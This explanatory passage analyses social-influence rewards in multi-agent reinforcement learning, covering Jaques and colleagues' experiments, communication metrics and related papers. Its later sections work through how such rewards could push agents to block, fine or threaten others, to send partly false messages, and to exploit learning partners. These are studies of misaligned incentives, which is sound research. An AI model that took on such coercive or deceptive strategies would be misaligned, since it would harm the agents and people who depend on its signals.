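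Jaques and colleagues describe the two moves as a kind of binary code and compare it to the waggle dance honeybees use to tell nestmates where food is. The code works only because the influencer stopped wandering. Suppose there is an apple out of the second agent's sight on 20% of steps. If the influencer moves right only for apples, a move to the right always means an apple. If it also wanders right on a quarter of the other steps, the same move means an apple only half the time (0.2 out of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25). The second agent then has less reason to respond, and the influencer earns less. The influencer loses almost nothing by standing still when no apples have grown, since there is nothing to collect.

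As explained earlier, a perfectly reliable signaller gets no influence reward if the weights in the marginal policy depend on what the influencer sees. So in these experiments, either the weights reflected what the influenced agent knew, or the influencer's policy stayed random enough for it to keep getting some reward for its signals.

In these episodes the influencer waits by the apples, as a free-rider would, while another agent cleans. The information it contributes may well help the group, because a cleaner that knows when to stay and when to return wastes fewer steps. But the influencer gives up nothing to provide it, so in the terms used here this is more coordination than cooperation. The inequity-averse groups solved the same game differently. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes and colleagues found that two of the five agents consistently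 cleaned large amounts of waste.

A few moments from a recording can show that signalling occurred, but not how much of the gain came from it. Jaques and colleagues report the same effect among influencers in Harvest, and say only that signalling explains the cooperation in some cases. To find how much of the gain comes from signalling, an experiment could scramble the influencer's actions before the other agents receive them and measure how much the collective return falls.

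### The box test

Jaques and colleagues also built a small environment in which the most influential action is easy to identify. One agent starts inside a closed box. The other can eat apples, which never run out, or use a special action to open the box. An A3C agent trained only on apples never opened it once its policy had settled. With the influence reward, the agent opened the box in 88% of runs, usually within the first few steps. In a run the researchers plotted, the agent opened the box on the second step, and the influence reward spiked then.

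The test confirms that the influence reward can motivate a helpful action that the task itself doesn't reward. But the problem is much easier than Cleanup or Harvest, because no agent has to resist a lasting temptation. Opening the box takes about one step that the agent could have spent eating, and the apples never run out, so the freed agent takes nothing away from its rescuer.

With the KL version of the reward, an agent that opened the box on the second step of every run would earn nothing for this fixed habit. An agent that opens it with probability 0.5 on each step can earn up to 0.69 nats for opening, and it frees its partner within four steps in 94% of runs. The reported 88% is roughly consistent with this behaviour, although ordinary exploration could produce the same pattern. The influencer also has a further reason to free its partner, because a freed partner can react to more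 of what the influencer does afterwards.

### Predicting the other agents

In the learned-model version, each agent contains a model of other agents, a second network that predicts what the others will do next. This version therefore doesn't need access to other agents' policy networks or a fixed order of moves. The second network shares the agent's convolutional layer but has its own fully connected layers and LSTM. It takes the agent's own view and all agents' latest actions as input, and outputs probabilities for every other agent's next action.

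The model learns from the actions the other agents take next. Its error on each prediction is the cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the action that followed. The error is 0.11 if that probability was 0.9, and 2.30 if it was 0.1. Training reduces the average error, so the predicted probabilities move towards how often other agents take each action in similar situations.

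An agent computes its influence by running the model with the action it took and with each alternative, then applying the same formula to the predictions. It needs to observe only other agents' behaviour.

Suppose agent k has to predict what agent j will do after k picks an apple. K's model must predict how all the agents' current actions will change the environment, including whether the apple will be gone and whether another agent will be in j's way. It must also predict what j will see, although j's window includes squares outside k's. Finally, it must infer what j remembers from j's past movements, because it can't observe j's memory.

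Jaques and colleagues extended training from 300 million to 500 million steps to give the model time to learn. The influence weights were also larger than in the basic version, at 0.62 rather than 0.146 in Cleanup and 2.52 rather than 0.224 in Harvest. In Harvest, the weight took 226 million steps to reach its full value. A slow rise seems especially useful here because the model's early predictions are poor, and the agent would otherwise learn from rewards based on them.

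### How errors distort the reward

In the learned-model version, an agent is rewarded for the influence its model predicts, which may differ from its actual influence. In the earlier example, j goes up with probability 0.9 after k moves and 0.1 after k stays, and k moves half the time. The true reward is 0.368 nats. If k's model has learned only part of this pattern and predicts 0.7 and 0.3, the reward falls to 0.082 nats, less than a quarter of the true value.

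The opposite error rewards an agent for influence it doesn't have. Suppose j ignores k completely and goes up half the time, and k moves on only 10% of steps. With few examples of what j does after k moves, k's model might wrongly predict that j goes up 90% of the time after a move, but correctly predict 50% after a stay. The marginal probability of "up" is then 0.54, and k receives 0.307 nats for each move and almost nothing for staying. At the weight used in Harvest, the reward for each move is about three-quarters of the reward for an apple.

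Errors of this kind are most serious for rare actions, because the model has the least data about them and the formula allows the largest rewards for them. The same lack of data can also bring back the common-cause problem. If k nearly always moves towards an apple when it sees one, the model has few examples in which an apple was in view and k stayed put. These examples are too few to reliably separate cases where j was following k from cases where j was heading for the apple. If k moves 95% of the time in this situation and the model wrongly attributes j's action to k's influence, the reward for moving is still at most 0.05 nats, but the reward for staying put could reach 3 nats.

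Overestimates of influence should tend to correct themselves, because the agent takes the overrated action more often and the model gets more data on what follows. Underestimates may last longer, because the agent has less reason to try the action and so produces few examples for the model to learn from. The other agents are also learning, so a model that was accurate a million steps ago may no longer be.

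The best settings found in the search suggest that good predictions mattered. Each agent minimises a sum of errors in which the prediction error has its own weight. The best weights for the influence agents were 15 in Cleanup and 11 in Harvest, compared with 1.3 and 1.7 for control agents with the same model but no influence reward. A larger weight makes sense if a bad prediction also makes the reward inaccurate.

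### Influence only within view

In the learned-model version, Jaques and colleagues count influence only when the influencer can see the other agent, because predictions about a visible agent are likely to be more accurate. In the best settings, the model also trains only on the actions of visible agents. The basic version doesn't need this limit because it uses the other agents' policies directly.

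The limit gives agents a reason to stay close together, as Jaques and colleagues acknowledge. An agent's window extends seven squares in each direction, and its influence reward is a sum over the agents inside it. The divergence is never negative, so another agent in view can increase the reward but not reduce it, and an agent with nobody in view earns no influence reward. Jaques and colleagues defend this side effect by arguing that people also seek one another's company, so rewarding proximity reasonably approximates human social motivation.

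Whether staying close is good for the group depends on the game. Agents in Harvest need to spread out, because a patch is more likely to run bare when several agents pick from it. In Cleanup, the river and the apples are some distance apart, and an agent that stays with the others at the apples isn't cleaning. But nearby agents can respond to each other more easily. Running the learned-model version with a reward for proximity alone would show how much of its effect comes from closeness, but Jaques and colleagues do not report this control.

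The control for this experiment trains the model of other agents in the same way but never uses the predictions to compute a reward. It tests whether learning to predict others is useful by itself, since the model shares a layer with the policy and training it could lead the agent to pick out information useful for its own decisions. The result supports this, as the control did better than A3C and reached a high collective return in Cleanup. The influence agents did consistently better than the control. Much of the improvement over A3C in Cleanup may therefore come from learning to predict others, with the influence reward adding the rest.

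### The final scores

Jaques and colleagues compare their results with scores that they attribute to Hughes and colleagues' inequity-averse agents:

| Method | Cleanup | Harvest | What an agent needs to know about the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3C baseline | 89 | 485 | nothing beyond its own view |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 | their rewards |
| Basic influence | 190 | 1,073 | their policies, for influencers |
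| Learned model | 392 | 588 | their past actions |

The basic influence version is well ahead of inequity aversion in Harvest but behind it in Cleanup, while the learned-model version is ahead only in Cleanup. Someone choosing a version without knowing which game the agents would face could not count on beating inequity aversion. Inequity aversion has a similar weakness, since guilt was the effective form in Cleanup and envy in Harvest. Both influence versions beat A3C in both games without showing any agent another's rewards.

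It is not certain why the learned model did so much better than the basic version in Cleanup. Jaques and colleagues suggest it helps that every agent can influence every other, which produces more influence reward and lets cooperation develop in both directions. But these agents also trained for two-thirds longer and learned to predict one another, which helped even without the influence reward.

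Despite these advantages, the order reversed in Harvest, where the learned model scored only 21% more than A3C and little more than half as much as the basic version. One plausible reason is the incentive to stay close, since agents do worse in Harvest when they crowd together. Another is prediction errors, which the larger influence weight would have magnified. The published scores aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

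The comparison with inequity aversion in Harvest also depends partly on fines. Collective return counts apples minus fines, and fines greatly reduce the return of Hughes and colleagues' envious agents. Each hit subtracts 51 from collective return, so six or seven hits per episode would account for the gap between 750 and 1,073. The basic influence agents may have managed the apples no better than the envious ones but fined each other less. That would still be a gain for the group, but it differs from learning to harvest with more restraint.

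The influence agents still outperformed their controls across the five best settings of each method, with five seeds per setting. This makes it less likely that one lucky setting produced the result, but it says little about how the method performs with typical settings. A later section covers the selection of runs and the attempts at replication.

A high return can also hide an unequal division. Jaques and colleagues therefore multiplied each collective return by 1 − G, where G is the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality:

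$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |r^i - r^j|}{2N \sum_i r^i}$$

N is the number of agents, and each r is one agent's return. If five agents collect 40 each, G is 0 and the group keeps its full score of 200. If four collect 50 each and the fifth gets nothing, G is 0.2 and the score drops to 160. If one agent collects everything, the score drops to 40. The influence agents still scored higher than their controls on this measure.

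The Gini correction matters most in Harvest, where a group can do well by having fewer harvesters. *Gossip Agents* (2026) describes earlier work on a version of the game whose beam temporarily removes its target from play. The agents first explored, then overharvested until the collective return collapsed, and finally learned to use the beam on one another. This made the harvest sustainable because fewer agents were active at any time and the apples could regrow, although no agent had learned restraint. The beam in Jaques and colleagues' Harvest only fines its target, so agents can't remove rivals from play, but a fine worth 50 apples might still keep a rival away from a patch. The Gini correction would only partly penalize this kind of exclusion. A group that shut out one of its five members and shared the apples equally among the other four would lose only a fifth of its score.

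## Rewarding influential messages

In the Cleanup recording, the influencer could signal only through its movements. Jaques and colleagues gave the agents a separate communication channel in their second experiment. On every step, each agent sent one symbol without penalty, and all the others received it on the next step. This is cheap talk, which self-interested agents tend to use badly. The experiment tested whether rewarding speakers for influence could give the symbols a useful meaning.

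### One output for acting, one for speaking

Each agent's network has two outputs, each with its own estimate of expected return. One determines the agent's action and is trained only on the environmental reward. The other determines the symbol the agent sends and is trained on αe + βc, where e is the environmental reward and c is the influence reward. At the next step, each agent's LSTM receives a vector of all five agents' symbols.

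The influence reward has the same form as before, with the speaker's previous symbol m in place of its action:

$$c_t^k = \sum_{j \neq k} D_{KL}\Big[\,p(a_t^j \mid m_{t-1}^k, s_t^j)\;\Big\|\;p(a_t^j \mid s_t^j)\Big]$$

The reward for messages is calculated as before, except that agent j is now the listener and alternative symbols replace alternative actions. If the listener moves up with probability 0.9 after one symbol and 0.1 after another, and the speaker sends each half the time, the speaker receives 0.368 nats for either symbol, as in the earlier example. This version still needs centralized training because the calculation uses the listener's actual policy network.

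Because the listener's view stays fixed, a speaker gets no influence reward for blocking the listener's path or eating its apples. The reward covers only the symbol's effect on the listener's next action. If a symbol leads a cleaner to stay at the river for ten more steps, the speaker is rewarded only for the first.

In the basic version, an agent could give up apples to gain influence. Splitting the outputs removes this incentive because the acting output gets no influence reward. The listener's acting output also trains only on its own environmental reward, and Jaques and colleagues argue that it can therefore ignore symbols that don't help it.

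The separation is only partial, however, because both outputs use the same convolutional layer and LSTM. Training adds the message output's error to the agent's total error with a weight of about 0.07, so the influence reward can still affect what the shared layers learn to represent.

### Scores and settings

The agents with influential messages reached a final collective return of 166 in Cleanup and 951 in Harvest. These returns are 87% and 96% higher than the A3C agents' 89 and 485, but a little lower than the basic influence version's in both games. Like the basic version, the agents scored higher than inequity-averse agents in Harvest and lower in Cleanup.

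The more informative comparison is with a control group that had the same two outputs and channel but trained its message output only on environmental reward. The influence agents learned faster and had a significantly higher collective return for most of training in both games than the controls. Jaques and colleagues show this in learning curves but do not list the control group's final scores.

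The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) points out that a channel adds capacity to a network, which might help an agent learn even without communication. Comparing with plain A3C agents cannot rule out this effect, but comparing with the control largely can, because the control has the same channel.

The best settings differed between the games:

| Setting | Cleanup | Harvest |
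|---|---|---|
| Number of symbols | 9 | 7 |
| Weight α on environmental reward (message output) | 0 | 1.0 |
| Weight β on influence reward | 2.752 | 4.825 |

In Harvest, a shift of 0.368 nats gave the message output about as much reward as 1.8 apples. The influence weight also reached its full value sooner than in the basic version, apparently after 1 million steps in Cleanup and 8 million in Harvest, compared with 140 million. Raising the weight slowly may matter less when the influence reward cannot interfere with the acting output learning to collect apples.

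In Cleanup, the best message output received no environmental reward. Jaques and colleagues conclude that influence alone can be enough to train an effective communication policy. Adding apples to the message output's reward might not help, for at least two plausible reasons. Most of an agent's apples have little to do with what it said, so including them adds noise. An agent in the field may also lose apples by telling a cleaner that they have appeared, because the cleaner will come and eat some. With α at 0, this loss doesn't discourage the message. The best result in the random search came at α = 0, but this doesn't show how much worse other values would have been.

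### Three measures of communication

A higher return doesn't reveal what the symbols were doing, so Jaques and colleagues defined three measures.

Speaker consistency measures how closely a speaker's symbols match its own actions. It uses the entropy H of the action given the symbol, and of the symbol given the action, each divided by its maximum:

$$\sum_{k} \frac{1}{2}\left[\sum_{c}\left(1 - \frac{H(p(a^k \mid m^k = c))}{H_{max}}\right) + \sum_{a}\left(1 - \frac{H(p(m^k \mid a^k = a))}{H_{max}}\right)\right]$$

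The paper describes the score as lying between 0 and 1, which requires averaging over agents, symbols and actions, although the printed formula sums over them. An agent that has two symbols and spends half its time cleaning and half eating scores 1 if it always sends one symbol while cleaning and the other while eating. It scores 0.53 if it sends the matching symbol 90% of the time, and 0 if it picks symbols at random.

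Jaques and colleagues call the other two measures forms of instantaneous coordination. Symbol-to-action coordination is the mutual information between a speaker's symbol and a listener's next action. Action-to-action coordination is the mutual information between one agent's action and another's next action. For both, they pool all the steps and report the highest value for any pair of agents, so one well-coordinated pair is enough for a high score.

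The influence agents had higher speaker consistency than the control agents, so their symbols indicated their actions more clearly. The control agents showed almost no coordination. The influence agents showed high coordination, but only when Jaques and colleagues restricted the analysis to steps where influence was at or above its mean.

An agent's influence exceeded its own mean on fewer than 10% of steps. This happens when influence is near zero most of the time and occasionally large. For example, if influence were 1 nat on 5% of steps and zero otherwise, its mean would be 0.05 nats, and it would exceed that mean on only 5% of steps. Jaques and colleagues infer that speakers kept describing their own actions, and listeners reacted only when the information was useful to them.

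Coordination is high at these moments partly because of how they were selected. A step has high influence when the listener's policy depends strongly on the symbol, and symbol-to-action coordination measures much the same dependence. But coordination is calculated across many situations, so it is high only if a symbol is followed by similar actions from one influential moment to the next. The result still suggests a fairly stable code.

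### Did influenced agents earn more?

Jaques and colleagues also examined whether agents that were influenced more earned more individual environmental reward. Over 100 combinations of settings and random seeds, the correlation between influence and reward was 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. If these are ordinary linear correlations, differences in influence account for about 45% of the variation in reward in Cleanup and 12% in Harvest. Jaques and colleagues take the correlations as evidence that the messages contained information useful to the listeners.

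The result is some evidence against speakers mostly gaining influence in ways that lower the listener's reward, since that would tend to produce a negative correlation. It is much weaker evidence that being influenced caused the higher rewards. The 100 conditions differed in settings such as the learning rate, and a good learning rate could help an agent both collect apples and use symbols. The counterfactual calculation avoids this common-cause problem on individual steps, but not when we compare whole training runs.

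Failed runs could produce the same pattern. An agent that has learned nothing acts almost at random whatever messages it receives, so it is barely influenced and collects few apples. A cluster of such runs would create a positive correlation even if influence made no difference among the agents that did learn. Plotting only the successful runs would help check this.

The correlation is also with individual reward. A well-informed listener in Harvest might reach apples sooner and leave fewer for the others. To test whether the messages help the group, one could replace a trained group's symbols with random ones and measure the change in both individual and collective return.

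### Speaking without being heard

In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) showed that speaker consistency can appear even when no communication takes place. They distinguish positive signalling, where an agent's messages depend on what it sees or does, from positive listening, where messages change the receiving agent's behaviour. Speaker consistency measures only positive signalling.

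Their agents play one-round games. Both agents see a table of payoffs, take turns sending symbols, then act at the same time. Each player has two, four or eight actions, and the payoffs are random and change each round. The agents' interests only partly overlap. The outputs for acting and for sending symbols share earlier layers, as in Jaques and colleagues' networks.

After training, the symbols gave information about the speaker's next action, and one agent in a typical pair seemed to announce its move clearly. Lowe and colleagues then repeated the training with every symbol replaced by a random one before the other agent saw it. They measured speaker consistency as the mutual information between an agent's symbol and its own action:

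| Training | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Symbols scrambled before arrival | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Message output never trained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate network for messages | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

Scrambling made no clear difference, even though no agent could have learned anything from the symbols. The cause was the layers shared by the action and message outputs. To choose well between two actions, a network has to form different representations of the situations that call for each. A message output connected to the same layers then tends to produce different symbols for those situations, even if its own connections are random. The effect mostly vanished with separate networks.

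When Lowe and colleagues replaced the symbol that an agent received, its policy barely changed in 89% of two-action games and in almost all eight-action games. This may be because the symbol added little useful information. A network trained to predict an agent's action from the payoffs did about as well without the symbol as with it. Agents in Cleanup and Harvest see different parts of the map, so they have more information to share.

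These results weaken the evidence from speaker consistency. Some consistency should appear in Jaques and colleagues' agents because the outputs share layers. But the control agents had the same two-output design, so shared layers alone don't explain why the influence agents scored higher. The two groups also had different settings, including a much larger entropy bonus for the influence agents' actions, which could account for some of the difference.

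Lowe and colleagues identify a separate flaw in instantaneous coordination. Suppose one agent always truthfully announces its next move, and the other always chooses its best response. With random payoffs, the best response to a given announcement is one action in half the games and the other action in the rest. The mutual information between announcement and action, pooled over all the games, is therefore zero, even though the listener depends completely on the announcement. So the near-zero coordination among Jaques and colleagues' control agents doesn't prove that they ignored one another's symbols, because their responses may have varied with the situation.

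Lowe and colleagues recommend measuring listening by the causal influence of communication, which compares the listener's responses to different symbols within each situation before averaging over situations. This is essentially the average of the influence reward for messages, and the two groups developed it at about the same time. Lowe and colleagues consider it necessary and sufficient for positive listening, but they warn that agents may exploit such measures and recommend using several. This warning is especially relevant when the measure is the training target. An influence agent that scores well on influence has done what its training rewarded, so evidence that its messages are useful must come from another measure, such as the task return.

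### A direct test of the influence reward

*Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) turns both kinds of measure into training targets and compares them with the influence reward. Its agents learn separately but always receive the same reward, so neither gains by misleading the other. They can still get stuck in a babbling equilibrium, and an entropy bonus for messages makes this worse by keeping the speaker's symbols close to random.

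Their signalling loss trains the speaker to send different symbols in different situations. The natural target is the mutual information between the speaker's symbol and its experience so far, x. Maximising this directly gave poor results, which Eccles and colleagues attribute to infinite gradients at the best policies. They instead minimise

$$L = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\lambda H(\bar\pi_M) - \big(H(m \mid x) - H_{target}\big)^2\Big]$$

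Here H(π̄_M) is the entropy of the speaker's symbols over all situations, and H(m | x) is their entropy in one situation. The loss is low when the speaker uses all its symbols about equally often overall but is fairly predictable in each situation. The target entropy is typically half the maximum.

The listening loss trains the listener to react to messages. The listener's network runs a second time with all incoming messages set to zero and learns to predict what the listener does on average without them. The loss rewards a large difference between that prediction and the listener's actual policy. This resembles the influence reward, but the loss changes the listener and covers all earlier messages as well as the last one.

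They tested these losses in two tasks. In the first, the speaker sees a handwritten digit and sends one of 20 symbols. The listener sees another digit and has to name the sum. Without information from the speaker, ten sums are equally likely, so the listener is right 10% of the time. In the second, Treasure Hunt, the treasure lies at the bottom of one of four vertical tunnels. One agent moves along a separate passage below the tunnels, where it can see the treasure but not reach it. The other agent can reach the treasure from above but has to search for it. Each agent can send one of five symbols at each step.

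Eccles and colleagues ran each final setting 50 times, counting a run as good if its final reward exceeded 0.2 for digits or 13 for Treasure Hunt:

| Addition to training | Good runs, digits | Good runs, Treasure Hunt | Average final reward, Treasure Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% | 12.45 |
| Influence reward for the speaker | 0% | no figure given | no significant gain |
| Listening loss | 88% | 64% | 13.94 |
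| Signalling loss | 98% | 84% | 14.22 |
| Both losses | 100% | 94% | 15.14 |

The influence reward produced no good runs with digits. Eccles and colleagues give a convincing reason: if the listener's responses are fixed, the speaker can maximise its influence while ignoring its digit. The listener in the earlier example goes up with probability 0.9 after one symbol and 0.1 after the other. A speaker that chooses its symbol by tossing a coin earns 0.368 nats per step. A speaker that reports whether its digit is odd or even earns the same amount if the listener's average response is weighted by each symbol's overall frequency. If the weights are instead the speaker's probabilities given its own digit, the odd-or-even report earns nothing and the coin toss still earns 0.368. The signalling loss does distinguish the two speakers, because the coin toss carries no information about the digit.

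The influence reward can favour informative symbols only indirectly, through the listener's learning. A listener that gains nothing from random symbols should eventually stop responding to them, and the speaker's reward then disappears. But this happens over many episodes, so the speaker's learning rule won't connect the drop in reward with any particular symbol. And if the listener ignores the symbols from the start, every symbol gets zero reward, which gives the speaker nothing to learn from. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly warns that agents may collect intrinsic reward by exchanging arbitrary messages without producing any useful collective behaviour.

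The two papers together offer a possible explanation for how influential messages helped in Cleanup and Harvest. Lowe and colleagues' result suggests that when acting and speaking share layers, symbols will carry some information about the speaker's actions by accident. A listener could find this information useful, and the influence reward could then strengthen the code. The high speaker consistency of the influence agents fits this account. The speaker in the digit task takes no actions except sending symbols, so it has no such accidental code to build on. This explanation is speculative, and it fits Treasure Hunt less well, because the speaker there does act but the influence reward gave no significant gain.

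The agents' incentives also differ. Speakers in Eccles and colleagues' tasks already benefit when the listener succeeds, but they lack a way to start communicating. In Cleanup, a speaker may have no incentive to inform others, and the influence reward provides one. The range of influence weights tested may also have mattered. Eccles and colleagues tried weights only up to 1.0 in Treasure Hunt, while Jaques and colleagues' best weights were 2.8 and 4.8, although weights are hard to compare between games with different rewards.

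Timing may have mattered too. When Eccles and colleagues limited their listening loss in Treasure Hunt to the most recent message, agents did no better than those trained without the loss. The influence reward also considers only the most recent message, but a report that the treasure is in the far tunnel stays useful for many steps, and a collector may need to hear it several times before setting off.

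They also tested whether the listener used the symbols it received. In trained pairs, they replaced all the speaker's symbols with one that usually indicated a particular tunnel. In the median run, the listener then reached that tunnel after 36 steps on average, compared with 101 without the replacement. This shows that the symbol caused the movement, which a correlation across settings and seeds cannot show. The codes were often crude. In the same run, the speaker reported only whether the treasure was in the rightmost tunnel, and the symbol for "yes" was right about 75% of the time.

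### Messages selected for their usefulness

Eccles and colleagues' results suggest changing the influence reward, either to reward the listener as well or to reward only shifts that help the listener. Researchers have since tried both.

*Wanting to be Understood* rewards agents both for influencing others and for being influenced. Its agents have no separate communication channel and communicate through movement. In one task, the first agent benefits in some episodes if the second goes to the top, and in others if it goes to the bottom. The second agent didn't cooperate when trained on the task reward alone, but with the added rewards it went to whichever end benefited the first. This fits Eccles and colleagues' finding that communication starts more easily when training gives the listener a reason to react.

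Martinez, Li and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning via Communicative World Models*, keep the influence term but weight it by usefulness. One agent learns to predict the environment and sends messages, and a second agent acts on them. The influence of a message is the KL divergence between the acting agent's policy with the message blanked out and its policy with the message:

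$$\text{ICE}_t = D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid o_t, \mathbf{0})\;\big\|\;\pi(\cdot \mid o_t, m_t)\big)$$

Training multiplies how much a message changes the acting agent's action by a usefulness score. The score combines how much the message raises that agent's own estimate of its return with how much better its action turned out than expected. Both are measured relative to their averages, and a negative total counts as zero. A message that changes the action for the worse therefore earns no reward, however large the change.

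Jaques and colleagues compare a symbol with the others the speaker might have sent, so a speaker that never varies its symbol gets no reward. Martinez and colleagues instead compare the message with a blank one, so a constant message can still count as influential if its effect differs from the blank one's. The sender is also trained to predict the next observation and reward from the message and the action taken, and this is mainly what stops it from settling on an empty message.

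After this training, they fixed the sender and paired it with new acting agents in unfamiliar grid-world tasks. In a task that requires finding a key and opening a door, the new agents reached 90% of the maximum score after 1.0 million steps, compared with 2.3 million for agents without messages. In two of the six tasks listed, the new agents had no significant advantage over the next-best method. These comparisons test the whole system, including the sender's model of the environment, and don't isolate the influence term. *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication* (2026) similarly adds a KL influence loss to training that values messages by their effect on decisions.

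Other methods don't use an influence reward. *Learning Communication Skills in Multi-task Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adjusts a sender's messages using gradients from the networks that receivers use to choose actions and estimate returns. The sender learns how changing its message would affect the receiver's success as well as its behaviour. But this requires gradients to pass between agents during training. Eccles and colleagues object to that because it effectively treats several agents as one.

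*RAVEN* (2026) trains messages on the gaps between the values of the receiver's possible actions, which measure how much return the receiver would lose by choosing wrongly. The sender has only four symbols, so it wastes one if it uses it for a distinction that wouldn't change the receiver's decision. In a navigation task with ten random seeds per version, communication raised the return by 9.82. Taking account of everything the receiver saw, and not just these gaps, lowered the return by 7.54, which removed most of the benefit. The test doesn't include an influence reward, but it supports the idea that how much a message helps its receiver is a better training target than how much information it conveys.

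*Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures listening by how much more reward the agents gain when communication is switched on. Its agents learned when to stay silent, transmitting on about 65% of steps, and by the end they performed about as well as agents that always transmitted. This is consistent with Jaques and colleagues' finding that messages matter only some of the time. *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers* (2026) studies agents that exchange ordinary text. It measures how far a message shifts the receiver's answer and, separately, whether the message corrects an error or reinforces one.

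Signals may help agents coordinate even when the agents do not all use them in the same way. In *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025), agents had to develop signals when the only things they all observed were the signal and the outcome. Every population reached the best possible level of coordination, but in some populations the agents used and interpreted the signals differently. Those agents could not coordinate with new partners. Measuring return and symbol-to-action coordination only among agents that trained together would not have revealed this problem.

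## When influence helps others and when it does not

The formula for the influence reward includes the other agent's probabilities but not its rewards, so an influencer earns the same amount whether the change it causes helps or harms that agent. In the worked example, the influenced agent goes up with probability 0.9 after the influencer moves and 0.1 after it stays. Going up gains the agent a point if apples have just grown above it, but nothing if the influencer has just eaten the last apple there. The influencer earns 0.368 nats in both cases. Harmful influence also never incurs a penalty, because a KL divergence cannot be negative.

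### Blocking, fining and threats

The learned-model version counts physical effects as influence, so an agent can earn reward by getting in another agent's way. Suppose agent k stands at the entrance to the only apple patch and, on each step, blocks it or leaves it clear with equal probability. If agent j heads in with probability 0.9 when the way is clear and 0.1 when it isn't, k earns 0.368 nats per step. Blocking the entrance permanently would earn nothing, as would any other fixed behaviour, so the reward favours blocking it unpredictably.

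An influence reward can also encourage agents to fine each other. A shot from the fining beam takes 1 from the shooter's reward and 50 from the target's. Suppose the target retreats with probability 0.9 after a shot and 0.1 otherwise, and the shooter fires on 10% of steps. Each shot then earns 1.238 nats of influence. At 2.52, the influence weight that Jaques and colleagues used for the learned-model version in Harvest, this is worth 3.1 apples, or 2.1 after the penalty for firing. At that weight, if the target's responses never changed, an agent rewarded only for influence and penalized only for its shots would do best by firing on about 35% of steps. At the basic version's weight of 0.224, the same shot earns only 0.28, which is less than the penalty of 1.

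The agents in the published runs cannot have behaved like this, because 350 hits in a 1,000-step episode would lower the collective return by nearly 18,000 points, and the reported returns were positive. A real target would also learn to keep its distance or shoot back. But the random search selected settings for high collective return, so it would have rejected any weight that led to constant fining.

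Agent k loses less by threatening to shoot j than by shooting. Suppose j retreats whenever k turns to face it, and loses one apple each time. Retreating is still better for j if staying carries more than a 1 in 50 chance of being hit. So k only needs to fire occasionally, and it earns influence reward every time j retreats.

Influence that harms the influenced agent can still help the group. In Hughes and colleagues' Harvest experiments, for example, the envious agents' fines helped to preserve the apples. An agent receives the same influence reward for a fine that protects a patch as for one that only drives a rival away from it.

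The influencer has some reason to leave other agents able to act. Its average reward from another agent cannot exceed the entropy of that agent's actions, so trapping the agent permanently would end the reward. However, an agent that keeps fleeing, or keeps going the wrong way because of misleading signals, can still respond in many ways, so harmful influence can still earn reward.

Jaques and colleagues consider influence arguably necessary for coordination, since two agents that handle an object together must respond to each other. But they accept that an agent may be able to influence another in a non-cooperative way. Whether the influence reward leads to cooperation may depend, in their view, on the environment, the task and the balance between that reward and the environmental reward. They also mention computer-game opponents that Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius designed to seek empowerment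 over the player's next state, increase their own empowerment and reduce the player's.

### The case for messages

Jaques and colleagues argue that influence through messages does not have this problem, because the listener can ignore a symbol that contains no valuable information. They add that the part of the listener that chooses actions is trained only on environmental reward, so the listener will change its action only if the symbol helps it earn more. They therefore hypothesise that influential messages must give the listener useful information. In support, they cite the positive correlation between influence and the listener's reward.

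An inequality makes the argument more exact. Let m be the symbol, a the listener's action and r its reward. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_m\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[r \mid a, m]\Big] \;\ge\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[r \mid a]$$

The left side is the listener's average reward if it chooses the best action for each symbol, and the right side is its average reward if it chooses one action for all of them. A listener that reads the symbols can still choose the same action every time, so the left side cannot be smaller.

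The inequality assumes that messages don't change the reward for each action. Cheap talk meets this assumption, but physical actions can violate it. An agent can ignore another agent's movements, but it still can't get through a corridor that the other agent is blocking.

A speaker can still harm a listener indirectly. Suppose the speaker fines any listener that disregards a particular symbol. The listener then does better by obeying the symbol than by ignoring it, but it would have been better off if the speaker had never made the threat. This is less likely in the message experiment because the output that chooses the speaker's actions receives no influence reward, so the speaker would have reason to fine disobedient listeners only if doing so brought it more apples.

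### What the argument assumes

The first assumption is that the agents meet repeatedly, as they do in the experiments by Jaques and colleagues. They point out that a speaker that sends unreliable messages loses influence over time, so it gains nothing by lying. They note that one-off encounters may not offer the same guarantee.

Repeated play limits lying but still allows a lot of it. Suppose all the apples are in one of two patches, each equally likely, and only the speaker can see which. If the speaker's reports are right 60% of the time, the listener still does best by following every report. A speaker that sends each symbol half the time then earns an influence reward of ln 2 (0.693 nats), the same as if it were always right. The listener finds apples 60% of the time, compared with 50% without reports and 100% with honest ones, so it gets only a fifth of the benefit that honest reports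 would bring.

A speaker that is rewarded for getting the apples itself has an incentive to lie the other 40% of the time. In Harvest, the message output was trained partly on environmental reward, which could create that incentive. The Cleanup speakers were trained on influence alone, so they had no direct incentive to mislead anyone, but they also had no incentive to be more accurate than it took to keep the listener's attention.

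The listener also has to keep learning. If its policy stops changing once it has learned to follow the reports, a speaker that is still learning can send it to the empty patch every time. The listener then finds no apples, which is worse than guessing, while the speaker still earns 0.693 nats.

Continued learning may not protect a listener from a speaker that plans for it. In opponent shaping, an agent accounts for how its behaviour will change what other agents learn. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* describes M-FOS, an algorithm that can shape opponents towards cooperation but frequently ends up exploiting them. M-FOS is not an influence reward, and an ordinary A3C speaker does not plan in this way. But the result suggests that a speaker can also exploit a listener through the listener's ability to learn.

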